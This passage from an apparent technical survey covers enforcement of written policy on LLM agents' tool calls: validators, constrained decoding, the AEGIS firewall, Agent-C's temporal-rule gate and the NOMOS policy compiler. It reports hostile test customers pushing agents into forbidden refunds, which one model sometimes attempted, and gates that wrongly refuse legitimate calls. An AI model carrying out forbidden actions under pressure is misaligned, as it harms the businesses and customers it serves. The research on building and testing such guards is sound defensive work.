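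The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation may be fully repeatable for a given batch, but the same request can land in a different batch each time. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding difference can swap their ranking, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). The model then continues from different text, which can lead an agent to make a different tool call.

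Serving software can prevent this, but it runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version that gives the same result whatever the batch, with an average slowdown of about 34%. That makes failures easier to reproduce and debug, but it doesn't make the output valid, because a model can still make the same wrong proposal, such as CRATE, every time.

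| How the system produces the action | Same input, same action? | Always valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Model, temperature above 0 | No | No |
| Model, temperature 0, ordinary server | Usually | No |
| Model, temperature 0, server unaffected by batches | Yes | No |
| Program takes the first valid option | Yes | Yes, if its rules and data are right |
| Program takes a random valid option | No | Yes, if its rules and data are right |

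### Adjusting strictness with real tools

Few later studies have tested a profiler like Gürsun's on agents with real tools. The closest ones compare levels of strictness or adjust the level by other means, and they support the idea that the right level depends on the task.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, kept the model and the task rules fixed and varied only how strongly a record of progress affected the agent. In their main test, a user directs a procurement project over 44 turns, asking for steps out of order and changing the plan partway. The agent must perform each requested step once, unless the user has cancelled it or its prerequisites are unfinished. A single error fails the episode.

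At the first level, the agent had only the conversation. At the second, it also saw an accurate checklist. At the third, a program showed it what the record implied for the current request, for example that a step was already done. At the fourth and strictest level, a gate also blocked actions that conflicted with the record. Zhang and colleagues tried similar levels on τ²-bench's airline tasks and on PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from free text that a planned task has become due. The larger model below is Qwen3-235B and the smaller one is Qwen3.6-35B.

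| Level | Procurement, larger model | Airline, larger model | PM-Bench, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Record shown | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Directive or notice the agent can ignore | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Gate refuses the action | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Enforcement worked best in the procurement project, where a program can tell exactly which steps are done. In the airline tasks, showing the record produced most of the improvement in task success. The gate scored only slightly higher, but it stopped every change that broke one of its rules. It made no difference to the smaller model, which rarely attempted such changes. On PM-Bench, the gate relied on a language model's judgement of whether a task was due. It refused about 22 choices per run, and 17 of those choices were correct.

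Small errors in the gate's inputs can also add up. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a model matches each user request to a step in the plan. When another model reworded the requests, the matching was still right on about 97.6% of turns, or roughly one mistake per 44-turn episode, but success under enforcement fell from 1.00 to 0.78.

A useful profiler would therefore need data on how often this particular model breaks rules that a program can check, and on how accurate the check is. Gürsun's profiler has neither, because it takes only the task description as input. The model matters for other kinds of structure too. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) argues that adapting the software around a model matters most when a task demands more than the model can reliably do. More structure can also make an agent worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment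 over Execution Trajectories*, found that on command-line tasks, prescribing only the first stages of a workflow could give a higher success rate than prescribing all of it.

Strictness can also follow an agent's track record. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes a system at Microsoft that handles tens of thousands of cloud-network incidents a month. It moves each type of incident through three stages:

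- **Agent.** For a new kind of incident, an agent investigates freely but needs approval to change anything.
- **Hybrid.** After at least 10 successful runs, with no safety violations and the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of them, the steps become fixed. The model only interprets, classifies or summarises information.
- **Program.** After at least 50 successful hybrid runs, further tests and a human review, ordinary code handles the incident without a model.

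If a procedure fails, the system moves it back a stage. This happened when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output and the code could no longer read it. The model handled the new format until the procedure qualified for the later stage again.

Over eight months, the share of runs handled by code alone rose from zero to about 45%, and the agent cost per incident fell by more than 70%. Malik also argues that each promotion preserves or improves safety, because fixed code is easier to reproduce and inspect. But there was no controlled comparison, and fixed code can also repeat mistakes reliably. Even 50 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%, so the tests and human review have to provide much of the assurance.

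Other designs set the strictness for each call. This suits customer service, where one conversation can include both a harmless lookup and an irreversible payment. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) rates each call's risk by how reversible it is and how much it affects. The same tool can be low-risk for a narrow search and high-risk for a bulk export, so a fixed label for each tool would be wrong for one of these uses. *SafeHarness* (April 2026), a security design that shares its name with the robot-arm system described earlier, has a program score each call's risk from 0 to 1. Low-scoring calls run and high-scoring ones, such as deleting a database, do not. A second model reviews those in between.

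### Profiling a policy by counting its rules

A builder can also profile a task from its written policy before running an agent. Kang and colleagues did this for τ²-bench by dividing its policies into individual requirements by hand, which produced the shares of ordered workflow steps given earlier. Some requirements, such as a 2 GB limit on a data top-up, can be checked from the call's arguments alone. Others depend on facts from the conversation or an earlier lookup, such as whether an order has been delivered. Ordered workflow requirements depend on the outcome of a previous step. For example, an agent may lift a line's suspension only after the customer has paid all overdue bills.

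| Domain | Requirements | Arguments only | Conversation or lookup | Ordered workflow | Share ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 43 | 14 | 27 | 2 | 4.7% |
| Retail | 28 | 0 | 27 | 1 | 3.6% |
| Telecom | 50 | 1 | 22 | 27 | 54.0% |

These counts suggest different designs for airline and telecom agents. Simple code that reads the call could check about a third of the airline requirements, but a telecom agent needs a component that tracks its place in a procedure. Of telecom's 27 ordered requirements, 20 come from the technical-support manual. Ordered requirements make up 24.1% of those in the account policy, so a company might reasonably use one design for billing and another for repairs.

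Tool design also affects the profile. The airline booking tool takes the whole reservation as its arguments, so a program can count the passengers by reading the call. Retail tools mostly take order and item numbers, so a check has to look up what they refer to. This is why retail has no requirements in the first column.

Some evidence suggests that the counts predict which mechanism will help. Kang and colleagues compared a verifier model given the policy as plain text with one given the policy compiled into a graph of ordered steps. The graph raised pass^4 by 0.325 in telecom, 0.150 in retail and 0.100 in airline. Telecom fits the prediction, but retail gained more than airline despite its smaller share of ordered requirements, and three domains are too few to establish a pattern. A count also gives equal weight to a rule that applies in every conversation and one that applies once a year,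 so a builder should weight rules by how often real requests involve them.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, asked instead which requirements a program could enforce. They estimated that a program could enforce 74% of the requirements across three agent benchmarks, τ²-bench, CAR-bench and MedAgentBench. Simple checks were enough for 95% of those, or about 70% of all requirements. This is compatible with the retail row above, because a program can look up an order as easily as it can read an argument. Half of the retail requirements need only such a lookup. The other half depend at least partly on what the customer or agent said, so the system has to record the relevant fact before a program can check it, as with approval in the inbox case.

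## Validating output and constraining the model as it writes

Some rules that a program can enforce concern only the tool call itself, such as which fields it contains and what values they hold. The simplest way to enforce them is to let the model finish writing, check the result with an output validator, and ask for a correction if it fails. Constrained decoding is stricter and stops the model from writing an invalid call. Agent-C, a research system, combines checking with generation to also enforce rules about earlier calls.

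### Check, report, retry

A validator usually works in four steps:

1. It parses the model's text into a tool name and arguments. Most tools expect JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values.
2. It compares the call with a schema, which lists the fields the tool accepts and the values each may hold.
3. If the call passes, the host runs it.
4. If the call fails, the host sends the model an error message instead, and the model tries again up to a set limit.

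For the return tool in the lamp example, a schema can require an order number, a list of items and a payment method, and reject an order number in the wrong format. It can also limit the length of a list, such as the passengers on a booking. But a fixed schema contains no facts about the shop or the conversation, so it can't check an order's status or the customer's consent. The host can partly work around this by looking up the customer's delivered orders in the database on each turn and building a new schema that permits only those order numbers, though enforcement then depends mainly on the lookup.

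*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) separates calls that break the schema from two kinds of failure that a schema check doesn't catch. Some valid calls fail when they run, for example because a file doesn't exist, and others run but do nothing useful for the task.

Even so, badly formed calls can account for most of an agent's failures. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Interface errors ended 82.75% of episodes when Qwen3.5 397B had to write its actions in one format, and 18.55% when it used another. A builder who saw only the first result might conclude that the model couldn't do the tasks.

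The same study tested error messages with another model, Qwen3.8 Flash Next. The model had up to three attempts at each action, with or without an explanation of what was wrong. In one task, it put both coordinates of a click in the x field and left out y. After reading the error message, it wrote a valid click and completed the task. Average scores were also higher with the messages.

The host in that study deleted the failed attempt and the error message once the model wrote a valid action. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) gives a reason to keep error messages from bad calls out of the context: they clutter it, and the model may base later reasoning on them.

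A useful error message gives the location of the fault, the value the validator found and the value it expected, according to *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026). In a test on 15 text games, agents that received only the raw error output did no better with eight calls than with four. With structured messages, a Llama model kept improving up to six calls. More retries are therefore useful mainly when each one gives the model new information.

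### A tool-call firewall

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) applies validation to security. It describes a program, Aegis, that intercepts the model's tool calls. Aegis extracts all the text in a call's arguments, including nested fields, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of known attacks, such as a destructive database command hidden in a search. It then checks the call against policies written as JSON schemas, and allows it, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review. If the arguments are nested too deeply to extract in full, Aegis treats the call as suspicious.

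Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. Its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the second or more that a model usually takes to respond.

A false-alarm rate of 1.2% is more serious than it looks because an agent makes many calls. If every harmless call carried that same risk, an agent making 20 of them would have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. But all six false alarms were legitimate database queries with "or" in their conditions, which resemble a common attack, so an agent that writes many such queries would trigger far more.

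Yuan and colleagues describe their evaluation as demo-oriented. They assembled the attacks from documented techniques, which the patterns are also meant to detect, and measured the delay on a local installation. The 48 blocked attacks show that the patterns work on known techniques but provide little evidence about new ones. They also did not measure whether agents with Aegis still completed their tasks.

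### Masking invalid tokens

A validator can run out of retries before the model writes a valid call. Constrained decoding avoids this by blocking invalid tokens as the model writes. The model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A program then uses a grammar, a formal description of the valid outputs, to track which tokens are allowed next. It sets the probability of every invalid token to zero (masking) and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 (renormalising).

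Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is invalid. The other two add up to 0.4, so the program divides each by 0.4:

- 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75
- 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

Constraining the model as it writes guarantees output in a valid form unless the model reaches its length limit before finishing. The method requires access to the token probabilities, so a developer who uses a model through a provider is limited to the version of the method that the provider offers.

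### How masking can hide a mistake

The mask removes a token only if no valid output could follow it. It doesn't account for how likely the model is to reach a valid ending, which can change what the agent does.

Suppose an order contains a lamp (item 1477) and a pair of shoes (item 9012). The customer wants to return the lamp, but the model tends to write 9833, the number of an item from another order. Without constraints, it starts with a 9 in 90% of cases and then completes a valid number only 1% of the time. In the other 10%, it starts with a 1 and always completes the lamp's number. The grammar permits only the numbers of the two items in the order.

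| Item number written | No constraint | Masking | Valid outputs in the model's own proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9012 (shoes) | 0.9% | 90% | 8% |
| 1477 (lamp) | 10% | 10% | 92% |
| Invalid number | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

Masking permits the 9 because the shoes' number starts with it, then blocks every continuation except the rest of that number. A validator would have rejected 9833 and given the model a chance to look up the right number. Masking here turns an error that software could detect into a valid request to return the wrong item. A fallback that submits the first valid option carries the same risk.

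The last column shows what the model would write if its invalid outputs were discarded and the relative probabilities of the rest stayed the same. The share for the shoes is 0.9 × 0.01 divided by the total chance of a valid output, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, which gives 0.009/0.109, or about 8%. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the general rule, which multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would reach a valid ending after writing it, then divides by that chance as it stood before the token was written. Calculating this exactly is usually impractical, as *GrammarRL* (2026) explains, because it requires the total probability of all valid continuations.

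Rejection sampling, which generates complete outputs and discards the invalid ones, gives the correct proportions but is slower. A validator that retries without giving feedback does this, and in the example it would need about nine attempts for each valid output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes this inefficiency as the reason for constrained decoding, and reviews methods that try to correct the distortion by estimating which prefixes are likely to lead to valid outputs.

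The example seems to contradict a proof in *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) that masking can't reduce the probability of the correct answer, provided that the grammar permits that answer and the prompt and earlier reasoning stay the same. Renormalising divides the probability of each permitted token by a number no greater than 1, so that probability can only stay the same or rise.

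The example satisfies the theorem, because the chance of choosing the lamp is 10% with or without masking. But masking raises the chance of a valid but wrong answer from 0.9% to 90%. This doesn't affect the score on a maths test, where wrong and unreadable answers both score zero. For an agent with a return tool, a valid but wrong answer is worse than an unreadable one.

### Tools that change during a run

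An agent may switch from ordinary text to a tool call, and the tool it names determines which arguments are valid. The available tools can also differ from one request to the next. Earlier constrained-decoding software prepared the whole grammar in advance, which is slow when the grammar keeps changing.

*XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its software lets the model write freely until it produces the marker that opens a tool call, then applies the grammar for that tool's arguments until the call is complete. It also reuses parts of grammars it has already prepared. In one test, where each request had 500 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908, 95.6% of the parts recurred even though no complete grammar did. On a function-calling dataset, preparing the grammars took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the previous version, and total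 response time was within 6% of unconstrained generation.

Other set-ups can be much slower. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long to answer school maths problems when constrained.

Li and colleagues also measured whether models made the correct function calls on the BFCL-v3 benchmark. The arrows in the table show the change when they turned on XGrammar-2. The last column is the difference between the other two.

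| Model | Valid format | Correct call | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.1% → 100% | 6.1% → 32.8% | 16.0% → 67.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.7% → 100% | 33.1% → 77.8% | 7.6% → 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% → 100% | 59.5% → 80.9% | 7.5% → 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.9% → 100% | 45.6% → 86.4% | 6.3% → 13.6% |

Correct calls rose sharply for every model, which is a strong argument for using constrained decoding with models that struggle with formats. But calls that were valid but wrong also at least doubled, because some of the calls that used to fail on format were wrong in content too. Checking calls after they are generated is therefore more important when constrained decoding is on. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) identifies wrong answers in a valid schema as the concerning case for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and the 1B model in the table gave such answers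 two thirds of the time.

### Whether formats harm reasoning

Developers have long worried that forcing a model to write JSON makes it reason less well. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on maths, science, logic puzzles and writing, and measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of masking. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format reduced accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking reduced it by an average of 1.6 points.

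Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy or improved when asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano did much worse when masking enforced formats other than JSON, so builders should test the combination of model and format they plan to use. The open-weight models recovered most of their lost accuracy when they answered freely first and then put the answer into the required format.

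Nguyen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about masking than Lee and colleagues after testing eleven open-weight models. With the same prompt and format, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. The results probably differ partly because of scoring. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from badly formatted output, while Nguyen and colleagues counted an unreadable answer as wrong. The stricter scoring is closer to an agent's situation, because a tool call that can't be parsed won't run.

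The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from rules that excluded impossible answers. For example, when models had to join the last letters of four names, the grammar allowed only four-letter answers. Forcing models to begin their reasoning with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on competition maths by 6.6%.

Both studies measured single answers, so neither shows what happens to an agent over many turns. Their results still support letting the agent reason in free text and constraining only the tool call. Software such as XGrammar-2 makes this possible.

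### Agent-C and rules about earlier calls

A grammar for tool calls can't determine whether the agent identified the customer before opening an order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce temporal constraints, which are rules about the order or number of actions. Developers write the rules in a small language with five main forms:

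- **Before:** whenever the agent calls one tool, it must already have called another.
- **After:** whenever the agent calls one tool, it must later call another.
- **Seq:** the run must contain one call followed by another.
- **Forall:** every call to a tool must meet a condition.
- **Exists:** at least one call to a tool must meet a condition.

The conditions can refer to a call's arguments, the results of earlier calls, and current facts in the database. The tools' developers supply read-only functions that look up those facts.

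The retail policy in τ-bench requires the agent to identify the customer, by email or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. For reading an order after an email lookup, the rule looks like this in simplified form:

`before(get_order_details(order), True, f: find_user_id_by_email(email), output(f) is a user and owner(order) = output(f))`

"True" means the rule applies to every order number. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, which can express "every" and "some". The translated rule is that for every step at which the agent reads an order, there is some earlier step at which it looked up a customer by email and got back the customer who owns that order.

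When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together. The call runs only if Z3 finds that they can.

| Proposed call | Lookups so far | What the solver finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read order 501 | None | No earlier lookup | Refused |
| Look up customer by email | None | The rule doesn't restrict this tool | Runs and returns user 17 |
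| Read order 501 | User 17 | Earlier lookup, and the owner matches | Runs |
| Read order 622 | User 17 | Earlier lookup, but the owner doesn't match | Refused |

The last row shows why the rule must check the database as well as the order of calls. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, an agent guarded by another system identified its customer correctly and then tried to open someone else's order.

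Rules that require the agent to do something later are harder to enforce. Agent-C permits any call after which the rules could still be met, so if a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C still lets it open one. If the model then tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C can mark the run as ending in error, but it can't make the model close the file. The formal guarantee covers only runs that end without this error.

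### Backtracking and resampling

With an open-weight model, Agent-C controls generation directly. The model writes the tool name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where the tool needs a number, Agent-C erases only that argument and the model writes it again. When the call is complete, the solver checks it. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C erases everything back to the tool name and the model tries again.

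Providers of closed models don't reveal the probabilities of all possible tokens, so this method can't be used with those models. Agent-C asks them for a whole new response instead. With either kind of model, after a set number of failures, Agent-C puts an error message in the context and lets the agent continue. It also refuses a call if the solver can't confirm that the rules can be met.

Agent-C works during generation, but its solver runs only once a tool call is complete, so it gives the same protection as a gate. In a comparison using Qwen3-8B, both methods kept every run within the rules, but backtracking discarded far less text and led to more runs that completed the task without a policy violation.

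| Method | Retail safe completions | Airline safe completions | Tokens discarded per model query, retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 42.1% | 39.3% | 18 |
| Resampling | 36.5% | 36.7% | 257 |

### Agent-C's results

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with DynaGuard and AgentSpec on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of the original τ-bench. They added 17 hostile tasks to each domain, in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. DynaGuard is a language model that checks calls against the policy in plain English, and AgentSpec applies rules that developers write as triggers and conditions.

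The main measure is conformance, the share of runs in which the agent kept to the policy. Across three Qwen3 models, conformance averaged 37.79% with no guard, 73.8% with DynaGuard, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C also raised conformance to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 77.4%, and for GPT-5, from 83.7%.

These averages include the hostile tasks, which particularly affected Claude. Without a guard, it conformed in only 23.5% of hostile retail runs and carried out the harmful request in 29.4%. One hostile customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card, and Claude tried to process it even though its prompt prohibited such refunds. With Agent-C, no model carried out a harmful request. The next table covers only the ordinary tasks.

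| Model and guard | Retail conformance | Retail safe completions | Airline conformance | Airline safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
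| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

DynaGuard reduced violations on retail tasks but cut safe completions by more than half. In a retail case that Kamath and colleagues examined, it rejected many calls. Agent-C did much better on retail tasks, although AgentSpec safely completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C with the same model. The gains for Claude and GPT-5 were small because those models already completed most of the retail tasks they could.

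*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives different overall rates of safe completion for Claude in its two versions. The rate rises from 71.8% to 75.2% in the first abstract and from 66.1% to 69.3% in the later conference abstract. The conference figures match the average of the results above when each task counts equally. The improvement is a little over three points in both versions.

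Agent-C also takes time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a guard and 409 with AgentSpec.

### Whether 100% means that the agent followed the policy

Kamath and colleagues measured conformance by analysing each trace after the run. Their methods section describes no rules for this analysis other than those they wrote for Agent-C to enforce. If they scored the runs with the same rules, every run that ended normally was guaranteed to conform. The 100% result would then confirm that the software works as designed, but it couldn't reveal a missing or incorrect rule. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from the English policy, and conformance was again 100%. If those rules were also used to score the runs, this result is little evidence that they were accurate.

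Two of the published rules show how a trace could satisfy Agent-C and still break the policy.

Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record that the customer has approved a change. The agent must call it before cancelling an order, but the rule doesn't check what the customer wrote. A model that misread "let me think about it" as approval could record a confirmation and cancel the order, and the trace would still conform to the rule. The tool could also distort the comparison with an unguarded agent. If the scoring required the call, an unguarded agent that asked for consent properly but didn't call the tool would count as breaking the policy.

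The second rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The published condition accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so Agent-C would approve a refund to a stranger's gift card unless the refund tool makes those checks itself.

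## Turning written policies into rules a program can check

Agent-C's refund rule accepted any gift card because its condition was looser than the policy sentence it came from. Every gate depends on translating written policy into rules. Commonly, people supply the policy and the facts a program can look up, and a language model drafts the rules. Someone or something then has to check the draft, because the gate will strictly enforce a rule even if it is wrong.

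In October 2026 Yu and colleagues described NOMOS, a compiler that divides the work between a person and a language model. For each domain, the person first writes a vocabulary of predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "the cabin is basic economy". Each predicate comes with a short program that evaluates it, a list of the tool arguments it reads, and a list of any tools that can satisfy a rule based on it. The vocabulary for the three τ²-bench domains has 34 predicates. The model only matches policy sentences to predicates and tools, so ordinary code can check much of its work.

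### One sentence through the compiler

NOMOS turns the airline sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule in four passes:

1. **Parse.** A program splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model chooses a condition from the vocabulary and the tools to block while it holds. It does this five times, and only candidates that most runs agree on survive.
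3. **Resolve.** A program checks each candidate. Here it confirms that the predicate and the tool exist, that the tool takes the reservation number the predicate reads, and that no other rule makes a contradictory demand.
4. **Materialize.** A program writes out the surviving rules, with a report of every rejection and repair.

The finished rule has five fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `AIR-AUTO-FBD-03` |
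| Type | Prohibition |
| Guarded tool | `update_reservation_flights` |
| Predicate | `cabin_is_basic_economy` |
| Source clause | "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" |

The model can only write the condition for blocking a call, and a program determines the type from that condition. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely, and some were reversed, blocking the case that the policy allowed.

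A rule can be written as a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition is true, or as a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition is true. The difference matters when a fact is missing. Suppose the agent tries to change a flight without opening the reservation. The gate has no cabin class on record, so a prohibition on changing basic economy flights doesn't apply and the call goes through. A precondition that the cabin is known not to be basic economy would block the call, and the agent would have to open the reservation first.

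Preconditions therefore fail closed, and they are the preferred form in NOMOS for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. For a prohibition, a builder can add a separate rule that requires the lookup. One of the hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used for scoring requires a reservation lookup, but none of the ten compiled airline rules does.

### What went wrong in the raw drafts

Yu and colleagues counted the defects in the drafts from Gemma 4 26B, a model small enough to run on a company's own hardware. A structural defect is a rule that names real tools but can't work as intended.

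| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Rule demands confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Condition reads an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| Rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| **All structural defects** | **29 (36.7%)** | **7 (13.2%)** |
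| Too few runs agreed | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicates merged | 42 | 45 |
| **Rules enforced** | **10** | **5** |

Most candidates were dropped as duplicates because five runs produced the same rule several times, so the low number of surviving rules understates the quality of the drafts. The compiler also repaired five defective candidates in each domain and passed them on to the vote, so the outcomes add up to more than the number of candidates.

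The most damaging defect came from a retail clause that tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocks every tool while the customer is unauthenticated. In the lamp refund, that rule would have had this effect:

1. The customer gives an email address, and the agent calls `find_user_id_by_email`.
2. The gate finds no authenticated customer and refuses the call.
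3. The agent tries the only alternative, `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, and the gate refuses that too.
4. No other tool can authenticate anyone, so the agent can never make progress.

The compiler finds this deadlock by comparing the list of tools that the rule blocks with the list of tools that can satisfy it. It then removes any tool that appears on both from the blocked list. The repaired rule still blocks ten tools, including those for reading orders and returning items, until one of the two lookups succeeds.

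Yu and colleagues tested what the checks contribute by running a separate extraction with all of them switched off. The compiler produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could not function, and five retail rules, three of which could not function.

A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. In one compilation by a frontier model, six of the 91 candidate rules for the airline read an argument that the tool lacks. The model also wrote an authentication rule for the airline, which has no authentication tools. That rule guarded all 14 airline tools and would have refused every call. One compilation can't show how often strong models make such mistakes, but the checks take milliseconds, so there is little reason to skip them.

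### Replaying rules over recorded runs

A rule can be well formed and still forbid the wrong thing. The telecom policy says to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". During development, the compiler turned this into a rule that passed every structural check but banned sending a payment request while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one.

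Yu and colleagues found the fault by replaying the rules over recorded runs of an agent with no gate. For each pairing of a rule and a tool, they counted how many calls the rule would have refused in runs that completed the task. The faulty pairing would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%), and about half of the successful runs contained such a request. The same rule applied to the tool for resuming a suspended line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. Removing the whole rule would have discarded a useful check, so the repair has to target only the faulty pairing.

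The replay flags any pairing that refuses at least 90% of such calls. No airline or retail pairing did, but one came close, refusing five of six flight bookings. Its rule requires the customer's confirmation, and most refusals for missing confirmation occurred because the agent had made a second change after the customer said "yes" only once. A high refusal rate can therefore mean that the rule is wrong or that the agent often broke it, and someone has to read the calls to find out which.

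Replay also needs recordings that include the calls a rule governs. No successful airline run issued a compensation certificate, so the replay couldn't test the rule for that tool. Replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, because the recorded conversation continues as if the call had gone through.

In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a model turns the policy into yes-or-no questions for each state-changing tool. It then writes a rule for when to allow the call, and code to apply that rule. A later step repairs the code using its results on logged calls.

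### What the checks miss

The basic economy rule was too broad. The tool it guards changes both flights and cabins, and another clause lets passengers change cabin even on a basic economy ticket. Cao had found the two clauses ambiguous when read together. An audit of the gate's refusals showed that all 15 calls blocked by this rule were attempts to change only the cabin, and Yu and colleagues identified four of these as false refusals. Their hand-written rules contained the same error, so comparing the gate with those rules could not have revealed it.

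A rule can also be too weak. For a test of a travel assistant, Yu and colleagues wrote a policy that allowed a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants. The compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. When one user asked the agent to send an email, the gate let through a calendar event the user had never requested. Structural checks can't detect either kind of error because they never compare the rule with the meaning of the written policy.

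The checks also examine each rule separately, so they can miss two rules that block each other. For example, one rule might forbid reading an order until the agent has opened the customer's profile, and another might forbid opening the profile until the agent has read an order. Each rule can be satisfied on its own, but together they make both tools unusable. Yu and colleagues wrote a two-rule file with this defect, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting an error.

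A builder could find such loops by listing the tools usable at the start of a conversation, then repeatedly adding any tool whose rules the listed tools can satisfy. Any tool left off the final list is unreachable. *Soteria* (2026) describes a more demanding method in which the agent writes a whole plan before acting. The program verifier Dafny then checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy.

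### Generated code with tests

Other systems have the model write program code, which can express conditions that a fixed vocabulary leaves out. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, ToolGuard, in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*. A model first links each policy statement to the tools it governs and writes examples of requests that comply with or violate the statement. A model then turns the examples into tests and writes a guard function for each tool, revising it until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.

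Zwerdling and colleagues tested the first stage by mapping the airline policy to its 14 tools by hand and comparing GPT-4o's mapping with theirs. Of the links GPT-4o made, 88% were correct (precision), and it found 77% of the links it should have (recall). They consider recall more important because an expert can delete a wrong link more easily than notice a missing one. Accuracy fell when they added irrelevant policies to the document, like those a real company handbook might contain.

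For the second stage, they wrote 61 tests that the code generator never saw. The guards GPT-4.1 wrote from the human mapping passed 82% of these tests on average, and those it wrote from GPT-4o's mapping passed 75%. Passing the generated tests is therefore weak evidence that a guard is correct, because misreading a sentence can lead to both a wrong guard and a wrong test.

With automatically generated guards, pass^1 rose from 0.450 to 0.685 on 22 airline tasks. In all 22, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the result doesn't show how often the guards would refuse a legitimate request.

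It is also unclear whether the guards can check consent. Zwerdling and colleagues describe guards with access to the conversation, but according to *PolicyGuard*, the generated code receives no chat history.

ToolGuard is already part of Langflow, a product for building agents. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that generates guard code from plain-language policies and reuses it in later runs. A developer can therefore review the code once, but has to regenerate and review it when the policy changes.

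### Proofs about the code

A proof covers every permitted input, including cases that no one thought to test. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote a policy function together with a formal contract that states what must be true before and after the function runs. For the refund policy, the contract could require that the function return "allow" only if the order's status is "delivered".

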